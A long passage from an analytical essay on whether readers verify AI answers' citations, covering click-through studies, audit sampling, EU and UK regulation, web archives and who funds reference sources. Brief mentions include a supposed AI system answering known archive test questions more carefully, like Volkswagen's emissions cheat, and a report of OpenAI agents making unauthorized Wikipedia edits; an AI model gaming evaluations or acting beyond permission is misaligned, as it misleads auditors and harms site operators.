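Newer figures come mostly from surveys and sound higher. In an Ipsos survey for a publishers' association, one in four ChatGPT users in Britain said they click through to links (Reeves, 2026, *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms*). In a 2026 Reuters Institute survey across 27 markets, 4% of people said they always or often click from a chatbot to the original source, compared with 19% for search engines (The Decoder, *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low*). The 4% is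 a share of everyone surveyed, including people who never use chatbots for news, so the rate among users must be higher.

A quarter of users and 1% of visits could both be right, because someone who opens one link a month counts as a user who clicks. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) measured checking by person and by answer in one experiment, reported in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*. Of the 197 people who saw answers with citations, 42% checked at least one citation while asking ten questions, but they checked only 9.8% of the answers. Checking meant holding the mouse over a citation number to see a web address, so even fewer people may have read the page.

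People seldom check sources even when their task is to judge accuracy. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to evaluate answers from nine chatbots. The students paid most attention to ChatGPT's references, but even there the click rate was about 12%. Twelve students are too few for a reliable rate, and larger studies that track browsing may attract unrepresentative participants. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) reports that most of the people approached for the study dropped out because they would have had to install a browser extension.

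A reader who doesn't click may already have what they needed. In *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments*, Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) call this "good abandonment". They built a measure to tell satisfied searchers from frustrated ones, but for searches that ended without a click, its balanced accuracy was only 0.68, where guessing would score 0.5. Since even this measure often misclassifies whether these people were satisfied, click rates can't show whether they were misinformed.

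### Why unopened links still raise trust

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) had 4,927 US adults read text from Google's AI Overviews on nine questions, such as how often adults need vaccines. Some people saw the text with reference links and some without. The links raised trust on average, and did so just as much when they were broken or invented. The effect was statistically significant for only three questions, which were about jobs replaced by AI, civilian oversight of the police and policies against inflation.

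Readers can't tell a broken link from a good one until they open it, so a company gains as much trust from either. Li and Aral also tried colouring the text to show how certain the model was, which lowered trust even when some of the colours marked high certainty. A company that wants people to trust its answers therefore has a reason to show links and hide the model's uncertainty.

Readers can sometimes tell when a citation is irrelevant. Ding and colleagues gave people ChatGPT's answers to their own questions with zero, one or five citations. Relevant citations came from a web search for the answer, and random ones came from a different participant's question. Citations raised trust, but five raised it no more than one, and people trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones. When people checked a random citation, they rated their trust in the answer at 7.55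 out of 10 on average, about the same as the 7.73 for answers with no citation. But while a web address can show that a page is off topic, it can't show that a page on the right subject lacks the claim, which seems to be the more common failure.

For *Search Arena* (2025), Miroyan, Wu and colleagues ran a website where people asked two unnamed AI systems a question and voted for the better answer. Voters tended to prefer the answer with more citations. For about 800 conversations, an AI judge also sorted the citations by whether the cited page supported the claim. An answer with one standard deviation more supporting citations than its rival had about 34% better odds of winning, and the same difference in irrelevant citations went with 31% better odds.

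These are correlations, and answers with many citations may have been better in other ways. Still, a company that trained its model on votes like these would teach it to add citations whether or not they support the answer's claims. It might also teach the model to avoid Wikipedia, since answers that cited Wikipedia did slightly worse. Miroyan and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia articles are often too broad for the question, or out of date for news.

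### When a few checkers are enough

The usual defence is that not everybody needs to check. Shareholders don't go through a company's invoices, because an auditor checks a sample for them. The few people who open an AI answer's sources may likewise be checking for everyone else. Of the chatbot users who told the Reuters Institute that they click through, 44% said they do so to verify facts.

Suppose each reader of a page has a probability *p* of noticing an error and reporting it. If *N* people read the page and act independently, the probability that nobody reports the error is

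(1 − *p*)^*N*.

If each reader has a probability *p* of 0.001 of reporting a mistake, the chance that none of 10,000 readers reports it is about 0.00005, so somebody almost certainly will. The value of *p* is a guess, but it is what we'd get if 1% of readers opened the source and one in ten of those spotted the mistake and reported it. On average, about 1,000 people would read the page before the first report, so the checkers mainly protect later readers.

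When an answer is written for one reader, *N* is 1, so an error goes unreported with probability 0.999. For example, Maine law gives a landlord at most 30 days to return a deposit under a written lease. If a legal advice website says 60, a lawyer or an annoyed tenant will probably complain, and the site can correct the number for everybody. If a chatbot says 60 to a tenant who has just described her lease, nobody else sees the answer and there is no page to correct.

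If ten thousand tenants got the same wrong number in separate conversations, about ten of them would notice and report it to the AI company, which could put the reports together and fix the problem. Nobody outside the company could do this, because the reports are as private as the answers. One safeguard therefore remains when answers are private, but it depends on the company. An AI Overview for a popular search is probably closer to a shared page, although its readers have no public discussion page for pointing out mistakes.

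AI answers written for each person may still draw on the same sources. In an experiment on The Washington Post's website in late 2024, 10,922 readers saw an AI answer above their search results that cited up to five articles, while 26,639 saw only the results. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) concludes that the AI answers raised "shared information consumption". If so, more people may be able to catch an error in a cited article, but not an error in the AI system's account of it.

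The formula also makes shared pages look safer than they are, because some errors are much harder to notice than others. Suppose each reader has a 0.002 chance of reporting each error in one half of the errors, and no chance of reporting any in the other half. The average chance is still 0.001, but half the errors remain no matter how many people read them. For about ten years, a hoax on English Wikipedia credited an imaginary Scotsman, Alan MacMasters, with inventing the electric toaster. It ended in 2022, after a 15-year-old noticed that MacMasters's supposed photograph looked doctored.

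Schools could teach more people to check sources. In The Star's *How to save Wikipedia from AI*, education researchers say that a few hours of instruction substantially improve students' ability to decide what to believe online. They are describing their own studies, and students may not keep checking at home. Even if lessons raised *p* tenfold, to 0.01, an error in a personal answer would still go unreported 99% of the time, so the lessons would mainly protect the people who took them.

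### Keeping a public record of AI answers

Recording AI answers where anybody can read them can also restore some of the protection of shared pages. The Internet Archive has begun doing this. Its staff write hundreds of questions a day based on the news and save the chatbots' replies, according to Slashdot's *The Internet Archive Now Captures AI-Generated Content, Including Google's AI Overviews*, which relays a CNN report from November 2025.

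*Ask Me Twice (Memory in the age of ephemeral AI)* (Graham, 2026) describes a larger project, in which the Archive sends a growing range of questions to many chatbots around the world on a schedule and saves the questions and replies, including any follow-ups, in the Wayback Machine. Asking repeatedly is useful because a chatbot's replies vary. If the questions covered deposits in Maine, the tenant might learn that the chatbot said 60 days in March and 30 in June, or 60 in one of every five attempts, though she couldn't look up her own conversation. Graham presented the project as unfinished in July 2026 and asked for help with it.

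Researchers have published collections too. Miroyan and colleagues released 24,069 conversations from 11,650 consenting people in 136 countries. Seo and colleagues released the 112,000 answers behind their audit of ten models, along with the code for scoring citations. They could retrieve only 58.3% of the different pages that the answers cited, partly because many forums block automated visitors. A public record of answers is much less useful to an auditor who can't also get the sources.

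A company could recognise the Archive's questions and answer them with extra care, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars cut their emissions when their software detected a test. Questions written by archivists also leave out what people say about themselves, and those details may cause a model to answer wrongly. Volunteers on a research website probably don't ask the questions they would ask in private.

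A random sample of real conversations would avoid these problems, but publishing it would expose people's private lives. 404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats* reports that a researcher found the chats on the Internet Archive. They were public because of sharing settings that some users may not have understood. Removing names would not be enough to protect people. In 2006 AOL published the searches of about 650,000 users with numbers in place of names, and The New York Times identified a woman in Georgia from her searches. People often tell a chatbot much more about themselves than they type into a search engine.

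A public record should therefore contain only questions written for it and conversations that people have knowingly donated. Outside auditors could read a random sample of the other conversations in confidence and publish only the totals, but they would need the company's cooperation.

### How many claims an auditor needs

An audit can be fairly small. In the AI Overviews that Xu and colleagues studied, the cited pages failed to support 11% of claims. At that rate, the probability that a random sample of 20 claims contains at least one failure is

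1 − 0.89^20 ≈ 90%.

Twenty claims are usually enough to show that failures occur, but not how common they are. For a sample of *n* claims and a true failure rate *r*, the margin of error (at 95% confidence) is about

1.96 × √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*).

An auditor who checked 200 claims and found 22 failures (11%) would have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, and so would report a failure rate of roughly 7% to 15%. If each claim took ten minutes to check (a guess), one person could finish in a week. Reducing the margin to one point would require checking about 3,800 claims, which would take that person nearly four months.

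This assumes that the claims are independent. Claims in the same answer are often wrong together, for example because the model relied on the wrong page, so auditors should check one claim from each of 200 answers rather than 13 claims from each of 15. A small sample will also usually miss rare errors. If one claim in 1,000 could seriously hurt somebody, a sample of 200 has only an 18% chance of including one. Auditors should therefore take extra samples from subjects where errors do the most harm, such as medicines.

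An audit could show the tenant how often the chatbot gets housing law wrong, though the sample probably wouldn't include the answer she got. Knowing the error rate would help her decide whether to check the statute. Publishing that rate would also give the company a reason to lower it.

### Can AI do the checking?

An AI system can check far more claims than people can, and some of the best evidence that this is useful comes from Wikipedia. In Nature Machine Intelligence in 2023, Fabio Petroni and colleagues described SIDE, a system that ranks Wikipedia's citations by how well the cited page seems to support the text, and searches the web for better sources. For the 10% of citations SIDE ranked lowest, people preferred its suggestion to the existing source 70% of the time.

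In 2025 Sina Semnani and colleagues at Stanford built CLAIRE, a tool that takes a statement from Wikipedia, searches other articles for anything that contradicts it, and shows the passages to an editor. They estimate that at least 3.3% of the facts in English Wikipedia contradict another fact in it. In a trial, experienced editors found 64.7% more contradictions with CLAIRE than without it in the same time. AI did much less well without a person. The best automatic system they tested could rank a contradictory statement against a consistent one correctly only about 75% of the time, when guessing would get 50%.

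Newer models may do better, but false alarms are hard to avoid when errors are rare. If 3.3% of statements are contradictory and a checker is wrong about one statement in ten, nearly eight in ten of its flags will be false alarms. That rate is tolerable if the checker only suggests what a person should read next, but not if it deletes text by itself.

AI judges in citation audits can agree well with people. Seo and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini as their judge and compared its verdicts with those of three people on 200 samples for each type of judgement. Agreement ranged from 0.79 to 0.88, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judge doesn't seem to have been biased towards OpenAI, since the company's GPT-5 came out as one of the worst at representing its sources.

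The greater danger is that the checker makes the same mistakes as the system it checks. Suppose an AI system gets 11% of claims wrong, and a checker misses one error in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, 1.1% of all claims will be wrong and still pass. If the checker shares the misconception behind half of the errors, and so misses all of those plus one in ten of the rest, about 6% will be wrong and pass. Someone who saw only the list of passed claims couldn't tell which had happened.

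Models do share mistakes. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared hundreds of them in 2025 and found that, on one set of tests, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models picking wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time. The more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies, so checking one company's model with another's helps less than it would if their errors were independent.

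Asking the checker whether the cited page supports a claim is safer than asking whether the claim is true, because the checker then relies less on what it learned in training. But the checker and the AI it checks could still misread the same awkward sentence in a statute, and a page planted to mislead would support a false claim.

### Repeating some of the checks by hand

A reviewer can find these shared errors by opening the sources for a random sample of the claims that the checker passed. Rechecking only the claims it flagged would miss them. If she finds no mistakes in a sample of 100, she can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of all the passed claims are wrong. With a sample of 40, the number of passed claims that people reviewed for Xu and colleagues, the limit is about 7%.

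The auditors would have to publish each answer, the claims they took from it, the checker's verdicts, the passages behind those verdicts and dated copies of the sources so that a stranger could repeat the review. They should choose the sample at random only after publishing the verdicts, so that nobody can revise the claims people are about to check. The dated copies may be the hardest part, because many publishers now refuse to let archives make them. Statutes are easier, since governments publish them. A tenant who doubted the audit's verdict on deposits could open Maine's statute and look for the 30 days.

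## What can the law require of AI companies and publishers?

Outsiders can repeat an audit only if they can get the answers, sources and figures behind it, which AI companies and publishers often prefer to keep private. A law can require them to share this material. The European Union and the United Kingdom both have relevant rules, but as of December 2026 none of them ensures that a reader can trace an AI answer to its source.

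Suppose a chatbot tells a tenant in England that her landlord may take eight weeks' rent as a deposit. The Tenant Fees Act 2019 sets the limit at five weeks for most tenancies there. She suspects a mistake and wants to know where the chatbot got the eight-week figure.

### What the EU makes AI companies publish

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act applies to companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Gemini, wherever the companies are based. They must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used to train each model. They must also have a policy for obeying copyright law, including any site's machine-readable refusal of data mining. These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and companies have until 2 August 2027 to comply for older models.

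In its template for the summary, the European Commission asks companies to name the large public datasets they used and describe their licensed data in general terms. They must also state whether they trained on users' data or AI-generated text. For pages that a company's own crawlers collected, the Commission asks for the top 10% of domain names, ranked by how much content the company took from each. Smaller companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is fewer.

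If a company had copied pages from ten million domains, its list would include only one million of them. If the tenant found gov.uk on the list, she would know that the company had used some of that site's pages, but not whether they included the guidance on deposits or whether that guidance affected her answer. Even a complete list of pages wouldn't show what affected her answer, because training keeps no record of which page led to which sentence. The template also leaves out pages that a system fetches to answer a question, unless the company trains on them too, even though these are the only sources the system can reliably name.

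The summary could help with the dispute over whether AI companies take news text from the Wayback Machine. If a company listed archive.org, publishers would have some evidence, though the listing wouldn't show that the text was theirs.

The Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine companies that break them. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also demand documents, test a model, order changes and, in serious cases, have a model withdrawn from the market. But Article 53 doesn't require AI answers to cite sources or be correct.

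### The UK's rule for Google

A British rule that took effect on 3 December 2026 comes closer to what the tenant needs. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, can set rules of conduct for companies it designates as having "strategic market status" in a digital market. It designated Google in general search in October 2025 and imposed its first such rule in June 2026. The CMA's *Notice under Section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* defines a publisher as anyone who makes content available on the web, so the rule protects Wikipedia and a hobbyist's page as well as newspapers. It covers answers shown to people in the UK, even if the publisher is abroad.

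Under the CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), Google must take "reasonable steps" to attribute content clearly and accurately in AI Overviews and AI Mode, and must give readers a clear way to open that content. One of the regulator's reasons is that readers should be able to test whether the content is true. But the rule lets Google balance attribution against readers' experience, "design aesthetics" and the diversity of sources, which gives it a lot of discretion.

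The draft went further, and its notes mentioned sources that made a "significant contribution" to an answer. Google objected that such sources are hard to identify and that it might have to show dozens of irrelevant or unreliable ones, and the CMA dropped the phrase. The CMA also dropped a reference to figures on factual accuracy, partly because only Google would have had to publish them and nobody could have compared them with other services, and partly because it had seen no evidence that Google was less accurate than similar services. The second reason is rather circular, since that evidence would come from comparable figures. Google now has to explain how it ensures and measures accuracy, but doesn't have to publish the results.

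Several publishers wanted a formal way to complain about wrong attributions. The CMA thought this too burdensome for a company that indexes billions of websites, and pointed out that publishers can use Google's thumbs-down button or withdraw the page from Google's AI features. But withdrawing a page could make things worse for readers. If an AI Overview cited the government's guidance for the false figure of eight weeks, and the government withdrew that page, the Overview would no longer cite the source that readers could have checked to find the mistake.

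The other main part of the rule lets sites withdraw their pages. Until 2026, a site could leave AI Overviews only by also leaving ordinary search results, according to Computer Weekly's *Publishers can now opt out of Google AI summaries and training*. Now it can refuse both training and "grounding" (using a page to write or check an answer), and Google may not rank it lower in ordinary results for refusing. The CMA's *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Publisher Conduct Requirement* allow two exceptions. Google doesn't have to remove text from models already trained on it, and it may still get the text from open datasets that collected it lawfully. Noroozian and colleagues want better methods for removing what models have learned, but say these offer no effective remedy once a company has released a model for anyone to download.

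Google opened the control to sites worldwide on 31 August, though sites can't refuse AI Overviews while accepting AI Mode. One media executive says in Digiday's *As publishers await click data, Google’s AI visibility push complicates the opt-out* that "everyone is holding off". This may be partly because a site gains little if it opts out alone. According to the CMA's *Proposed Publisher CR roundtable summary*, one participant suggested that Google could simply use a competitor's content instead. The reader would then get an answer based on the second-best page, although the best one would still be in the results below. In a comment, a Georgetown University institute expected the CMA's proposed rules to change search market shares only marginally (KGI, 2026). If that is right, publishers will still depend on Google for most of their search visitors.

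Google also has to tell publishers how often their pages appear in its AI answers and how often readers click on them. It released these figures worldwide shortly before the deadline. International Business Times Australia's *Google Search Console Now Shows Clicks From AI Overviews and AI Mode* reports that the figures combine AI Overviews with AI Mode and omit individual searches. In an early check of ten sites, the average click rate was 2.7% in AI features and 7.1% in ordinary search. Lily Ray, a search consultant, found rates close to zero for pages that give definitions. Ten sites are too few to support firm conclusions, and each publisher sees only its own figures. But the Wikimedia Foundation could publish its figures, which would show how often people click through to Wikipedia from Google's AI answers.

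The CMA can fine Google up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the rule. Google must report on its compliance every six months in the first year. In its *Publisher CR Compliance Reporting Notice*, the CMA asks for the methods and results of any audits Google has done. The rule doesn't apply to OpenAI or any other company, and its duty to attribute doesn't cover Google's Gemini app. If the tenant used either company's chatbot, the rule wouldn't require the chatbot to show her a source.

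### The European competition case

The European Commission is examining AI Overviews too. In December 2025 it opened a formal investigation into whether Google broke EU competition rules by using publishers' pages and YouTube videos in its AI services, according to Journal du Net's *Les éditeurs en ligne portent plainte contre Google auprès de la Commission européenne*. The investigation was still open on 29 October 2026, when five French groups representing publishers and marketing companies filed a complaint to add evidence from France. Google had launched AI Overviews and AI Mode there on 22 July.

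The groups compared their members' traffic before and after the launch, but gave no figures when they announced the complaint. People close to the case told Journal du Net that traffic generally fell, but by very different amounts between sites. A before-and-after comparison is weaker evidence than Agarwal and Sen's randomised experiment, because news traffic often drops in summer anyway.

Fines can reach 10% of Google's global annual revenue, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*. The Commission can also order a company to change its conduct. But the dispute is about the terms on which Google uses publishers' work, so the publishers could win payment, or a better way to refuse that use, without any ruling on whether the cited pages support Google's AI answers.

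The case is separate from the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.7.2026* (2026), which found under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, that Google favours its own services, such as shopping and flight comparison, in search rankings.

### Legal deposit of websites

Legal deposit puts a duty on publishers instead. It began with printed books, and many countries have extended it to the web. Two of these countries have very different rules about who can read the collected material.

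| | United Kingdom (since 2013) | Australia (since 2016) |
|---|---|---|
| What libraries may collect | Websites published in the UK, including pages behind a login, but not works that are mainly film or sound | Australian websites, through large sweeps of .au addresses and captures of selected sites |
| Who may read it | Registered readers, one at a time in each library, from a week after collection | Anyone, apart from some restricted material |
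| Where | On computers inside six libraries, unless the site's owner agrees to open access | Online, through the National Library's Trove service |

A British deposit library can ask a court to order a publisher to comply with its duty to deposit publications, and an Australian publisher that ignores a deposit request from the National Library can be fined. Neither law generally covers foreign websites, and the United States has no equivalent duty for websites.

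British publishers accepted a broad duty in exchange for limits on access. A publisher can also ask for a renewable embargo of up to three years if earlier access would harm its business. These limits don't damage the record, which will survive even if the publisher closes.

The access restrictions on the legal deposit collection make it nearly useless for everyday checking. Suppose a chatbot cites a letting agent's page to a tenant, and the page later changes. To read the old version, she might have to take a three-hour train to the British Library in London and register as a reader, and she couldn't take a digital copy home to show her landlord.

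Access through reading rooms can also be interrupted. A cyberattack on the British Library in October 2023 made the UK Web Archive unavailable for more than a year, including the captures that site owners had agreed to open to everyone.

Australia's national library collects websites under legal deposit and still lets people read the archived copies at home. Britain could allow the same for just the deposited pages whose live versions have changed or disappeared.

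### What the Hachette case decided

In the United States, where the Internet Archive is based, copyright is the main limit on what an archive can show. The Archive's best-known legal defeat was over lending scans it had made of printed books. It normally lent scans to one reader at a time for each printed copy that it or a partner library owned. In the spring of 2020, with libraries closed, it lifted that limit for about twelve weeks. Hachette and three other publishers sued over 127 titles.

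The publishers won in 2023, and a federal appeals court in New York upheld the result in September 2024. The court held that lending whole scans was not fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission, mainly because the scans served the same purpose as the publishers' own ebooks and could replace them in the market. The Archive did not take the case to the Supreme Court. It says it has withdrawn more than 500,000 books from lending.

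The court did not rule on the Wayback Machine, searching inside scanned books or showing short extracts. After the first ruling, the Internet Archive said it could still display short portions, such as the page cited in a Wikipedia footnote. So a reader can sometimes see the cited page but not the rest of the chapter, where the author may qualify the claim.

A newspaper could try to extend the court's reasoning to captures of articles it still sells, since a free copy might replace a paid one. The argument would be much weaker for a page that nobody sells any more. In the EU, a 2019 directive lets libraries and archives copy works in their collections to preserve them, but this exception doesn't allow them to put the copies online.

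### Removing a page and recording the removal

European privacy law also lets people ask an organisation to erase personal data about them. It makes an exception for archiving in the public interest if erasure would seriously damage the archive's purpose. The law's preamble describes this kind of archive as one with a legal duty to keep records, a description that fits a national library better than a private archive.

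Courts have looked for remedies short of deletion. In *Hurbain v. Belgium* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights accepted an order that the newspaper Le Soir remove a driver's name from the online version of a 1994 report on a fatal accident. The driver had since obtained legal rehabilitation. The newspaper could keep the original article in its archive, so the record survived, though a search for his name no longer led to it. An English court can go further and order a website's operator to take down a statement that the court has found defamatory.

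An archive that has to remove a page can still leave a notice in its place:

```
Address:       withheld (contains a person's name)
Captures:      3, from 12 May 2019 to 8 January 2024
Removed:       14 November 2026
Reason:        personal data, at the request of a person named
Sealed copy:   kept; researchers may apply
Objections:    to the archive's review panel
```

Without such a notice, a reader who followed a footnote to the page might think somebody had invented the source. The link checker built by Rao and colleagues would also wrongly classify it as invented. The archive could prevent this by also sending code 451, which web servers use for pages unavailable for legal reasons.

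An archive can remove one file without spoiling the proofs for the others. In a Merkle tree, the proof for a neighbouring file uses the removed file's hash but not its text, so the archive can delete the text and keep the hash. If the record is short, though, someone might be able to work out the text from the hash. Somebody who knew that the page said "… was convicted of theft in Exeter in 2009" could try every name in the phone book until the hash matched. To prevent this, the archive could add a long random number to each file before hashing it, and delete the number along with the file. A reader who had saved both the file and the number could still prove that her copy was genuine.

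Some orders will require the archive to destroy the sealed copy as well, and sometimes even the notice would identify the person. In those cases, the archive could publish only how many pages it removed each month and why. An outside reviewer should be able to inspect the individual decisions, because readers would have no other way to check the totals.

### Should the law make AI companies show their sources?

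A more general law could require every large AI service to show which documents it retrieved for an answer, and to say clearly when it retrieved none. Google told the CMA that it already has good reason to attribute its sources. It probably does have good reason to show links, but it has less reason to make sure they support the text, because links raise readers' trust even when they are broken.

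A list of links would add little **cost**, since the system already has a record of what it fetched. Showing the evidence for each claim would take more work and more space. The AI Overviews that Xu and colleagues studied averaged about 13 claims, and 13 quotations could be longer than the answer, so most of them would have to be hidden behind a button. Legal and technical staff would also take up a larger share of a small company's budget than of Google's. The law could apply only to services above a certain size, just as the EU's strictest rules for online platforms apply only to those with at least 45 million monthly users.

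**Box-ticking** is a more serious problem. Google's AI Overviews already include links, but the cited pages don't support every claim. If a regulator checks only that links are present, companies can comply with links that don't support their claims. A better law would require outside audits of whether cited pages support the claims, and require the results to be made public. The CMA worried that accuracy figures would put Google alone at a disadvantage, but a law covering all large services would largely avoid this.

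A company that feared penalties for bad citations might drop obscure sites and rely on a few well-known partners, so large publishers might gain at the expense of small ones. That would be a loss for readers, because AI Overviews can lead them to sites they would otherwise have missed. Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the domains cited in Overviews did not appear on the first page of results for the same search. The CMA's *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026) offers some protection in Britain, because it obliges Google to rank results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria, including in its AI features.

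Requiring citations would also make them more valuable, and some publishers already sell that value to advertisers. In Digiday's *Google expands AI search click data to publishers globally*, one executive says of the brands his company deals with, "They’re trying to buy the influence on the actual paragraph of the answer". An AI answer could correctly cite a page that an advertiser paid for, and the page could fully support the claim, so the answer would have to repeat any label marking the page as paid content.

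**State influence** is the hardest objection to answer, because a government that can demand sources may start to choose them. In 2021 China's internet regulator published a list of 1,358 outlets whose news other websites may republish, and left out Caixin, a magazine known for its investigations. A democratic government might start with a milder measure, a register of trusted outlets that AI companies must favour, but a later government could change the register.

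The law can reduce this danger by requiring companies to disclose the sources they used rather than telling them which to use. Readers could then see when an answer relied on state media, and the government would not need a list of approved sources. The UK's rule for Google has no such list either. In the United States, courts have more readily accepted laws that make companies disclose plain facts than laws that make them express a judgement, so a requirement to list retrieved pages would probably have a better chance in court than a requirement to rate their quality.

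Under such a duty, the tenant in Plymouth would see either a page with the eight-week figure, which she could compare with the Act, or a statement that the chatbot had retrieved nothing.

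## Who should maintain these sources, and who should pay?

Even if every AI company had to name its sources, readers could check them only while somebody kept them online, which takes staff, servers and electricity every year. A government can pay to keep its statutes online, though governments don't always maintain their own sources. Encyclopedias and web archives depend on donors, grants or customers, and some of those customers are now the AI companies whose answers people want to check.

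### The end of the CIA World Factbook

The World Factbook was a free reference work on the geography, people, government and economy of every country. The CIA produced a classified version in 1962 and a public one in 1971, and later put it on the web. On 4 February 2026 the agency announced that the Factbook "has sunset". The notice, CIA's *Spotlighting The World Factbook as We Bid a Fond Farewell* (2026), gives a short history of the Factbook but no reason for ending it.

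The CIA took down the old editions as well. Willison (2026) reports in a blog post, *Spotlighting The World Factbook as We Bid a Fond Farewell*, that every page of the site redirected to the announcement. Price (2026), in *CIA Ends Publication of Its Popular World Factbook Reference Tool*, cites a Heise Online report confirming that the earlier versions were gone. Links in schoolbooks, news reports and scientific papers stopped working the same day.

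Other people had kept copies. The Wayback Machine has taken more than 28,000 captures of the Factbook since 20 January 2017, according to Marcum's *The World Factbook is Gone*, though that total doesn't show how recently each page was captured. Until 2020 the CIA also published the whole site once a year as a single file. Willison downloaded the 2020 file (384 megabytes) from the Internet Archive and put it on GitHub for anyone to browse. LLRX's *The CIA World Factbook, the Access to Information Crisis* (2026) lists several other places to find old editions.

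Suppose a chatbot tells a teacher that Everest is 8,848 metres high. She can read in Willison's copy of the Factbook that Nepal and China agreed on 8,848.86 metres in December 2020, and that the Factbook rounded this to 8,849. The copy is less useful for checking a country's population or president, because nobody updates it. Much of the Factbook's population data came from the US Census Bureau's International Database, which she could consult directly. But Marcum, a former White House budget official, explains that other agencies reimburse the Bureau for such work, and he doesn't know how losing the CIA's contribution will affect the database.

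Willison could easily republish the old Factbook because it was in the public domain and he didn't need permission. It is much harder to find someone to do the work every year. Marcum has bought the address worldfactbook.us and offers it to anyone who will pay for and run a full restoration.

### Five kinds of maintainer

The table gives one case of each kind of maintainer.

| Maintainer | Case | Yearly income and spending | Who can overrule it | How it could fail |
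|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers with a foundation | Wikipedia and the Wikimedia Foundation | $245.5 million and $216.6 million (2025–26) | The Foundation's board, on money and servers; courts | Too few editors or donors |
| Non-profit archive | Internet Archive | $26.8 million and $23.5 million (2024) | Its board; US courts | A lost lawsuit or a bad year for donations |
| National library | Trove, at the National Library of Australia | About A$8 million a year from the government (2023–27) | Ministers and parliament | Budget cuts or political orders |
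| University | Harvard's copy of data.gov | About $6.7 billion and $6.8 billion for all of Harvard (2024–25) | The university's governing board | Other priorities, or pressure on the university |
| AI company | Grokipedia | No separate figures | Its owner | The owner changes it, neglects it or shuts it down |

The Wikimedia Foundation is in good financial health. Its summary of the latest accounts reports reserves equal to 16.4 months of spending, with $100.3 million spent on software and technology and $31.1 million given in grants (Wikimedia Foundation, 2026). But unpaid volunteers write the articles, and the Foundation's April 2026 review of trends says the total number of active editors is still falling (Wikimedia Foundation, 2026). The review adds that companies now pay doctors, lawyers and scientists to train AI models, while experts who improve Wikipedia articles are unpaid.

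The Internet Archive has much smaller reserves. Its tax filings, summarised by Civic Intelligence, show a loss of $9.0 million in 2023 and a surplus of $3.3 million in 2024. At the end of 2023 it owed $20.1 million and had assets of $16.6 million, according to ProPublica's *Internet Archive*. A year later its assets slightly exceeded its debts, but its cash had fallen by 46% to $7.2 million, according to Impala's *Internet Archive*. That cash would cover less than four months of spending at the 2024 rate.

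The Archive costs little for what it does. It reached a trillion archived web pages in October 2025. Its 2024 budget also paid for scanning books and other work, but even if all of it had gone to the Wayback Machine, keeping a million pages would cost about $23.50 a year.

A national library has a legal mandate and often legal deposit rights, but ministers control its budget. Trove, the online service through which Australians read their national web archive, came within months of running out of money in 2023. The government then promised A$33 million over four years and about A$9 million a year after that. Politicians can also replace the people in charge. In May 2025 President Trump dismissed the Librarian of Congress, Carla Hayden, partway through her ten-year term.

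Governments have less control over universities than over their own agencies, but they can still disrupt university funding. In April 2025, two months after Harvard published its copy of the government's data, the administration froze more than $2 billion in research grants to the university. The dispute was about other matters, and a federal judge later ruled the freeze unlawful. Still, Harvard was relying on money from the same government whose deleted records it was keeping. Its published accounts cover the whole university, so an outsider can't easily tell how much it spends on the copy or how long it plans to fund it.

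AI companies would do better to pay for sources that other people run than to run their own. They have the most money, but a source they control can't be an independent check on their answers. They can also drop a service when it stops suiting them. In 2024 Google stopped offering cached copies of pages in its search results, and later that year it began linking to the Wayback Machine instead. xAI's Grokipedia went about five months without ruling on readers' corrections.

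### What AI crawlers cost

AI companies already add to the costs of running these sources, because each page their crawlers request uses the host's equipment. *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, 2025) explains why these requests are expensive for the Wikimedia Foundation. When somebody opens a popular article, a nearby data centre usually has a recent copy and can send it cheaply. If nobody nearby has requested the article lately, the request goes to a core data centre, which costs more. People tend to read the same few articles at any one time, while crawlers request everything, including articles that hardly anybody opens, so crawler requests are more likely to reach a core data centre.

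In April 2025 Mueller and colleagues reported that bots made about 35% of page views but at least 65% of the most expensive requests. If both percentages describe the same kind of traffic, a bot's page view was

(65/35) ÷ (35/65) ≈ 3.4

times as likely as a person's to be an expensive one. The 65% is a share of the costly requests and doesn't mean that bots caused 65% of the Foundation's costs.

Mueller and colleagues also found that bandwidth used to download images, video and other media had grown by 50% since January 2024, mostly because of automated programs. This leaves less spare capacity for busy days. When former US president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, many people played a 90-minute video of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan. Network traffic doubled, some of Wikimedia's connections filled up, and some readers had slow page loads for about an hour.

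The Foundation doesn't seem to have updated the 65% figure. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Quo Vadis, Crawlers?* (March 2026) says the Foundation now blocks or slows about 25% of all automated requests, up to billions a day. Many crawlers evade such limits by paying companies to route their requests through ordinary people's home internet connections, so each request seems to come from a different household. In October the Foundation said OpenAI's agents had sent it millions of requests, which may have contributed to a partial outage in May, according to Help Net Security's *Rogue OpenAI agents made unauthorized Wikipedia edits and millions of requests* (2026).

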